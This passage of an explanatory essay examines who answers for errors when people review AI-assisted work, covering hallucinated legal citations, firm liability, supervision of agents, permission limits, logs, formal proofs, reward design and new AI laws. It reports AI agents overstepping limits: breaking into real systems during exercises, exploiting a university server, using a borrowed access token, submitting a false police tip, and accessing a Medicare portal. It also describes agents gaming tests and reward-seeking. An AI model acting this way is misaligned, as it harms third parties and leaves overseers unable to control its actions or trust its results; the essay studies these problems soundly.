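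Audits can have serious gaps even after one partner signs the opinion and a second partner reviews the work. PCAOB staff reported that in 46% of the audits they inspected in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. All of those audits had been signed and reviewed this way. Inspectors deliberately choose many risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and a deficient audit doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. But many auditors fell short even though they knew that inspectors might read their files.

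### The firm's part in a missed error

A person who signs off on delegated work needs time to check it, and their employer often controls how much time they get. Suppose a partner reviews the work of five junior lawyers, who each write one 20-case brief a week. If each brief takes four hours to check, the partner spends 20 hours a week on review. If AI doubles the juniors' output, review takes 40 hours, and a firm that doesn't add reviewers has in effect decided that some briefs will only be skimmed.

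Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that time pressure and productivity targets make it rational for officials to accept an AI system's recommendations. He reports that in his own research, people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers, and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors. He recommends testing whether reviewers can still catch failures after long exposure to a system. AI also doesn't always save time. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 patient conversations found that AI drafts can add editing work, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *AI drafts for patient portal replies may increase primary care clinician editing*.

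In 2025, Deloitte Australia's review failed to catch fabricated material in a report for the country's employment department. The report, written under a contract worth about A$440,000, examined the system that penalizes welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, noticed that it cited works that did not exist, and it also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of GPT-4o, and it agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said the report's recommendations had not changed.

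A refund falls on the firm, which decides how many people review a report and how long they have. Unlike a typical court fine, it also grows with the size of the job. If the firm had to refund a final instalment of A$110,000, a quarter of the fee, then with a 10% chance of an error and a 30% chance of detection, each unchecked report would cost it A$3,300 on average. That would pay for 33 hours of checking at A$100 an hour. With a 2% chance of an error, the average cost would cover less than seven hours. The embarrassment probably harmed Deloitte more than the refund did, but it depended on an outside expert reading the references closely.

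Courts can also hold firms responsible. In Delaware's Court of Chancery, a firm shares liability for its lawyers' violations unless there are exceptional circumstances. Will nevertheless spared Rollo's firm. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports that she gave weight to the firm's existing rules on AI, which restricted unapproved tools and required experienced lawyers to verify output, and to its mandatory training, which more than 200 employees had completed. According to ComplexDiscovery, another firm told an appeals panel that it banned AI drafting but never produced the policy, and the judges struck its brief and referred the matter for discipline.

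Sparing firms with good systems rewards them for building those systems. But a firm can more easily prove that 200 people attended a course than that they had time to read the cases. Will's July questions to the firm covered its policies, how it had communicated them, its safeguards and its training, but not workload or deadlines. If courts judge firms only by their policies and training, firms have a reason to invest in those and leave reviewers as busy as before.

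### One signer or several

One argument against focusing on the last signer is that the firm chooses the AI tool, sets the deadlines and keeps much of the money the tool saves, while the signer pays the fine. Replacing a careless signer won't help much if the next one has the same 40 hours of review to do. Blame can also fall on someone with even less power than the signer. Anderson's firm fired the law clerk, which Kearney called "a misallocation of responsibility". He wrote that new lawyers can fairly expect supervision.

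However, people may check less when they share the duty. Suppose one lawyer would lose $15,000 over a false citation in the 20-case brief. With a 10% chance of an error and a 30% chance of detection, skipping the $400 check costs $450 on average, so the lawyer checks. If a second lawyer faces the same penalty and either lawyer's check would protect both, the first does better by skipping the check when the second is more than 11% likely to do it. If neither knows what the other will do, they can settle into each checking one brief in nine, which leaves 79% of briefs unchecked. At ten times the penalty, fewer than 1% would go unchecked, so the problem is worst when sanctions are small.

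Real cases have followed this pattern. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes a California dispute over custody of a dog in which one lawyer cited two invented cases. The opposing lawyer responded without noticing they were invented, then cited them herself in a proposed order, which the trial judge adopted. Her client lost the right to object to them on appeal. In Hennepin County District Court's *Nuvola v. Wright* (2025), a Minnesota lawyer said he hadn't checked his opponent's citations because he thought he had the winning argument. The judge found this troubling but imposed no sanction on him.

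Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the ABA's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that it would be "somewhat of a slippery slope" to sanction lawyers whose own filings are accurate. A duty to check the opponent's work might also make the original author less careful, as a second signer can. Teams face the same risk, including Skitka's two-person crews and a paper's co-authors.

Hagens Berman, a large American law firm, has defended itself with a version of the fairness argument. Law360's *Hagens Berman Seeks To Limit Sanctions For AI Mistakes* reports that the firm argued the court should spare it and the lawyers who neither drafted the briefs nor knew about the AI. A Kansas court took a broader view of a team's duties in a patent case against Overstock. It sanctioned four lawyers, although one had admitted to being mainly responsible for drafting a brief with ChatGPT's help, according to Law360's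 *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief*.

A firm can share responsibility by making one named person accountable for checking the citations, while the firm itself answers for whether that person had enough time. After the *Lifetime Well* order to explain, Goldin reached a similar agreement with Anderson's firm. Anderson's firm must send Goldin every filing at least 48 hours before the deadline, with a copy of each authority, and Goldin must certify his review when he files it.

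## Supervising AI agents by their results and by their steps

A lawyer who asks a chatbot for cases still files the brief and emails the client personally. An AI agent can do these things itself, so it can cause harm while producing a correct result. If an agent emails a confidential document to the wrong person while looking for cases, the client has reason to complain even if every citation in the brief is right.

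Agents also work faster than people can read. Suppose an agent takes 300 steps in 20 minutes, where a step might be opening a file, running a command or sending a message. A supervisor who needs 30 seconds to understand each step would spend two and a half hours reviewing them all. If ten agents ran at once, reviewing their 20 minutes of work would take 25 hours.

Logging an agent's steps takes almost no effort, however. A lawyer has to write down each check, perhaps from memory, but the software that runs an agent can record every command as it happens. The main worry about a log for the 20-case brief was that the author might invent it, whereas an agent's log may be genuine but go unread.

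Fines also work differently for agents, which have no savings or license to lose, so a fine can influence only the people who set an agent's permissions or train it. But agents can respond to being told what they may not do. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that a company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise because the company had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic reran parts of the session with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

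### A software fix and 600 emails

Suppose an online shop charges sales tax twice when a customer uses a discount code. The manager asks an agent to fix the error and gives it access to the source code, the order database, the web and the shop's email account. The agent corrects the faulty line and runs 40 test orders, which all produce the right totals. It then emails 600 customers promising refunds, but 120 of the customers never overpaid, and every recipient can see the others' addresses.

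A manager who checks only the fix would conclude that the agent did well. To decide how to supervise each kind of action, the manager can ask whether the finished work would reveal any harm in time to undo it. If it would, testing the result is enough. Otherwise, the action needs a limit or an approval beforehand.

| Action | Would checking the fix reveal a problem? | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
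| Edit a copy of the code | Usually | Test the result |
| Change the test orders | No, because an easier test also passes | Keep the tests where the agent can't edit them |
| Look up documentation online | No | Allow reading, but not forms or logins |
| Read customers' orders | No | Supply invented orders, or only the affected ones |
| Email customers | No | Approve the text and the recipients first |
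| Put the fix into the live shop | Yes, but perhaps after customers have paid the wrong price | Approve first, and keep the old version ready |

Most of the 300 steps probably involve editing or testing a copy of the code, where the agent's method matters little. In a session that Willison describes, Claude Fable needed measurements of a text box in his browser. It wrote code that sent them to a server, which saved them in a file Claude could read. Few people would have thought to list this as a permitted method. The method was harmless, and a second model used the same tricks to find, test and verify the fix.

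### Harm that a correct result can hide

Agents can be just as inventive with other people's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described Claude models exploiting a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form and getting around restrictions on data. Some cases involved US government websites.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes several cases. During a researcher's statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token, or digital key, from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. In another, Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a university-hosted tool it needed for a scientific analysis, so it exploited a flaw to run commands on the university's server. Both results could have been correct,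 and someone who checked only the results would have had no reason to object.

In the Philadelphia case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On July 18 it reached a police page about an unsolved murder and sent a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The tip was a successful example of filling in a form. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them in October, because their website had marked it as spam.

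Anthropic calls most of the behavior it reported "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. The company says the cases had minimal real-world impact. They show that checking results can miss this kind of harm, but not how often, because Anthropic doesn't compare them with the number of tasks in which nothing went wrong.

In a more serious incident in June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed Australia's Medicare statistics portal while doing a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) adds that three other government systems may have been compromised. A supervisor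 who checked only whether the agent's research answer was useful would not have found the breach.

Outsiders may also be slow to find out what an agent has done. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reports that officials were furious that OpenAI took months to disclose what had happened. An opposing lawyer can look up a false citation in a brief, but a government agency may not know that an agent has read its files. The chance of detection then depends heavily on the company that runs the agent, which has a reason to keep quiet.

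### Approving one step at a time

Some supervisors make the agent ask before every step, then allow or refuse the command or message it proposes. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%.

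These figures do not measure how many requests people approve without reading. Someone who read every request carefully would also approve 93% of them if 93% were sensible. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some may have stopped approving each step and started watching the work instead. That can be a reasonable way to supervise edits to a copy of the code, but interrupting the agent cannot undo an email it has already sent.

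Employers could measure how often people approve AI agents' requests without reading them by planting requests that nobody should accept. Researchers did something similar by planting errors in AI-drafted replies to patients, and the doctors who reviewed the replies missed about two-thirds of the serious errors.

People do pay attention to some prompts. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, studied more than 25 million browser warnings. Firefox users continued past about a tenth of its warnings about malicious or fraudulent sites, but Chrome users continued past 70% of its security certificate warnings. Approval rates for agents' requests probably also depend on how the requests are designed and how often they appear.

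Supervisors have more reason to read an agent's requests for approval when the agent asks less often. If one step in 1,000 is harmful and each takes 30 seconds to read, a supervisor who reads every step spends more than eight hours to stop one harmful step. If the agent asks only before it emails customers, and one message in 50 is harmful, a supervisor who reads each message for two minutes stops one harmful message every 100 minutes. Requests for approval at every step also resemble the "Verify" prompts in Skitka's flight simulations, which made no significant difference.

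The content of the request also matters. A useful request would show the shop's manager the full message, the number of recipients, how the agent chose them, and whether they can see each other's addresses. The manager could then compare a few names with the order records and approve all 600 emails in one decision. A request that read only "Allow the agent to send email?" would give the manager very little information.

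### Limits that apply when nobody is watching

Permission limits don't require a supervisor's constant attention, but somebody has to choose them well, because a list of banned actions allows anything its author forgot to include. The instructions for the Philadelphia test barred Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but Anthropic acknowledged that they "did not rule out form submissions".

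A list of permitted actions has the opposite weakness, because it blocks useful steps that its author forgot, perhaps including the one in Willison's session. Blocking too much is usually better than allowing too much when an agent sends messages, makes payments or acts on other people's websites. A blocked agent can ask for permission, but a false murder tip may waste an investigator's time before anyone notices the error.

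Limits can also reduce the damage from an action that the supervisor allows. If the shop's email account lets the agent send only ten messages an hour, the manager might notice the refund promise after ten customers have received it instead of 600. Read-only access to the order database would prevent the agent from deleting orders, but not from reading customers' names.

A technical limit is stronger than an instruction if it works. In the four security incidents, Claude's prompts stated that it had no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the systems and left the connection open. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the systems had been isolated as intended. Anyone who sets a limit should therefore test it before the work starts, for example by trying to send an email from an account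 that should be blocked.

Software can also check individual actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks any action it flags before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This avoids asking a person about hundreds of harmless steps, but classifiers miss things too. Anthropic tested the classifier that guards its coding products on the company's three main security incidents and found that it would have blocked two.

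By the time of its October report, Anthropic had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring was reliable. It had also moved some public evaluations offline or stopped running them. The online shop could similarly take away the agent's email account. The agent could still fix the tax error, and an employee could write to the customers who had overpaid.

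### Logs that nobody has time to read

A log doesn't help the people affected until somebody examines it. Claude sent the Philadelphia tip 72 days before Anthropic discovered it on September 28, according to a TechCrunch report that Bot Mutiny cites. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

Logs are hard to examine in large numbers. Anthropic's first search for security incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of everything a model wrote and did in a session. It missed a set of transcripts with internet access, one of which contained the fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, which would take a person about 77 working years at one minute each.

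AI therefore has to do most of the reading, which creates a new opportunity for automation bias. A supervisor who sees only the sessions the AI flagged can't learn what it missed. One remedy is to read a small random sample of the sessions it passed, much as PCAOB inspectors read audit files even when nobody has complained. Logs are weaker evidence when the agent can influence them or can reason in ways they don't record.

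Logs are most useful when a supervisor knows what to look for. Software can list every outgoing message, database change and use of a password on one page, so the shop's manager can learn that the agent emailed customers without reading all 300 steps. If something has gone wrong, the manager can then use the full log to find which 600 people received the email and which 120 were not owed a refund.

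### Results that anyone can check

An agent that can see all 40 test orders could also produce the right totals by treating those orders as special cases. The manager can guard against this by keeping another 20 orders hidden until the end. Even if the agent gets all 60 right, it could still get a later order wrong.

A machine-checked proof can show that a program meets its specification in every case. The specification states precisely what the program must or must not do. The proof is a chain of logical steps from the program to the specification, and a small checking program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. If the checker works, it rejects any invalid step, whoever wrote it, so nobody has to trust the author or read a log to know that the proof is valid.

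Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced such proofs for 123 open-source software libraries, in collaboration with Theorem. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code, the form that a computer runs, and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The project built on fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. The proofs cover all inputs up to a size limit, not just the ones a fuzz test tries.

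According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover inputs under 64 megabytes to 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test feeds data into a library. They establish that the program will finish normally, without a crash or a memory-safety error, on a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V processor and Linux. They don't cover larger inputs, code that those entry points don't reach, or any difference between the model and a real computer.

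These proofs also don't show that the program does what its users want. A shop's checkout that charged every customer nothing could still be proved never to crash. The shop would need a different specification, such as "charge tax once, on the discounted price". A proof about the code doesn't show what the agent did while writing it either, so the email to 600 customers would still go unnoticed.

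Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that even after a proof passes the checker, people still need to ask whether the formal model matches the program and whether the specification matches what they want. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells verification services, so they have an interest in emphasizing the difficulty, but their examples are convincing. In a test called SysMoBench, AI models wrote formal descriptions of real software. Nearly all the descriptions had correct syntax, but they matched the code only about 46% of the time. This is less of a problem for Anthropic's proofs because they are about the compiled code rather than an AI's description of it.

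Another of their examples involves the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45. An AI model that translated the claim into formal language added the assumption that x is a natural number. This contradicts 3^x = 5, which has no natural number solution, and contradictory assumptions can be used to prove anything, including the false claim. An agent rewarded whenever a proof passes has an incentive to change the claim in ways like this.

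People can concentrate on the specification if they don't have to read the proof. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal. People guided an agent that wrote the specifications, and other agents wrote proofs, which counted only if the checker accepted them against the approved specifications. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and rules for how the processor behaves. At 100 lines an hour, a person would need 260 hours to review those 26,000 lines and 65,000 hours to read the proofs.

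Few workplace tasks have a result that anyone can specify this precisely. A lawyer can't prove that a brief is persuasive, and the shop can't prove that an apology is tactful. When a proof is possible, a supervisor can let the agent choose its method, as long as it works in a closed environment where it can't affect anyone else.

### Rewards for answers and rewards for steps

Training is the closest thing to a penalty that an AI model faces. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader can score the final answer (an outcome reward) or the individual steps (a process reward).

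*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), an early comparison of these methods, found that the two kinds of feedback led to similar rates of wrong answers, and that outcome feedback needed less human labeling. But models trained only on outcomes more often reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. In the best system, which learned from feedback on steps, 3.4% of correct answers had faulty reasoning, compared with 14% in the previous best system.

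In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained models to pick the best of many attempted solutions to harder problems. A model trained on about 800,000 human labels on individual steps picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for a model trained only on final answers. The two models had different training data, but a smaller comparison with matched data also favored labels on steps.

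These papers are now mainly of historical interest, because their models were far weaker than today's and could only write out solutions, not act on websites. Developers also had trouble with process rewards. In its report on the R1 model (2025), DeepSeek said it was hard to define a step or to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. It also warned that a model can learn to exploit an AI grader that scores steps.

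A newer concern is that models may learn to do whatever they believe the grader rewards, regardless of what it scores. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, July 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. Each version was taught that its grader rewarded one behavior and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions chose the behavior the grader was said to reward more often than earlier ones did. The experiment covers a single run of an older model, so it doesn't show how strongly current products do this.

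If the same thing happens in other models, a developer can't solve the problem by replacing outcome rewards with process rewards. A grader that checks only whether the tax error is gone gives an agent no reason to avoid sending unwanted emails. If the grader reads the steps instead, it can penalize the emails, but the agent may learn to produce steps that look good to the grader. Holmström and Milgrom's theory predicts a similar problem with employees.

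The evidence doesn't establish that outcome rewards caused the unintended actions that Anthropic reported in October, though such rewards could encourage "persistence" because it often helps a model finish a task. When Anthropic investigated the earlier security incidents, it found no single root cause for one model dismissing signs that it was attacking real systems, but more alignment training reduced such biased reasoning in a separate test.

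### Who answers in law

Courts and lawmakers have mostly held the people and companies behind an agent responsible for its actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered it to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. By the same reasoning, the shop couldn't avoid responsibility for a misleading promise of a refund because an agent wrote it.

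Under California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault. The statute therefore doesn't decide how a developer, a firm and the employee who supervised the agent should share the cost.

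The European Union's AI Act relies more on process accountability. Developers of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring and credit decisions, must build them to record events automatically and to let people oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to override or stop it, and its design must help them stay aware of automation bias. Organizations that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, monitor how the system works, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

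These duties have not started yet. The EU planned to apply most of them from August 2026, but agreed that year to postpone them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027, for high-risk uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as toys. The high-risk rules probably wouldn't cover the shop's software agent, but they would cover an agent that rejected job applicants.

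An organization could keep every log for six months and appoint a trained supervisor, as the Act requires, and still overlook an incident for 72 days. The duty to monitor the system may help, but how much will depend on whether regulators ask what supervisors read and whether supervisors can catch planted errors.

Two proposals in the United States, neither of them law, would make developers liable for more of the harm. The AI LEAD Act, which senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would let people sue over defective AI systems under product liability law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes a newer discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The draft could cover a breach like the one at the Medicare portal if it happened in the United States.

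The case for developer liability follows from Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation. Anthropic can search 481 million transcripts for signs that a model works around restrictions, while a shop sees only its own sessions. A large developer can also pay for more harm. But the shop knows which email account it connected and how many customers are in its database, and it would have less reason to limit the agent's access if the developer paid for all the harm. Dividing the cost according to who could have prevented the harm would give both a reason to take care, although courts would have to determine how much each contributed.

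### Answering for more actions than anyone can read

Suppose the manager supervises ten agents that together take 3,000 steps a day, and has time to read 200. If three of the steps are harmful, a random sample of 200 has about a 19% chance of including any of them, and the harm may be done before the manager reads the sample.

It seems unfair to blame the manager personally for failing to notice a step under those conditions. The manager also can't control how an agent interprets every error message. Spatola warns that human oversight can become "procedural theater" when a reviewer is present but has no realistic chance to examine a decision. He also argues that the right to override a system has to work in practice.

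But the manager may have chosen to run ten agents. Someone who can't supervise 3,000 steps can use fewer agents, give them less access, or make them wait before contacting anybody. Having too many actions to review is therefore a weak excuse for a person who decided on the number, but a much better one for an employee whose firm assigned ten agents and left no time to supervise them. The firm should then answer for the workload, as it should when it gives a partner 40 hours of briefs to review each week.

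The manager can fairly answer for the smaller set of decisions that a person had time to make. These include which accounts the agent could use, which actions needed approval, whether anybody tested the limits, and how quickly the shop responded to a problem. This resembles an engineer's responsible charge, which depends on directing the work rather than drawing every line. If only 30 of the 3,000 steps are messages to customers, the manager can reasonably be expected to read all 30, which would take an hour at two minutes each.

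Firms could also meet a standard based on these decisions only on paper. A firm might keep an impressive permissions policy, approve every exception and claim to have supervised the agent properly. The people harmed would have no way of knowing that the policy had not restricted the agent. One answer is to separate compensation from blame. The shop would repay customers for any loss the agent caused, however good its procedures were, and could seek a contribution from the developer. The manager would face personal discipline only for a careless decision, such as connecting an unrestricted email account to an agent whose job was to fix a tax calculation.
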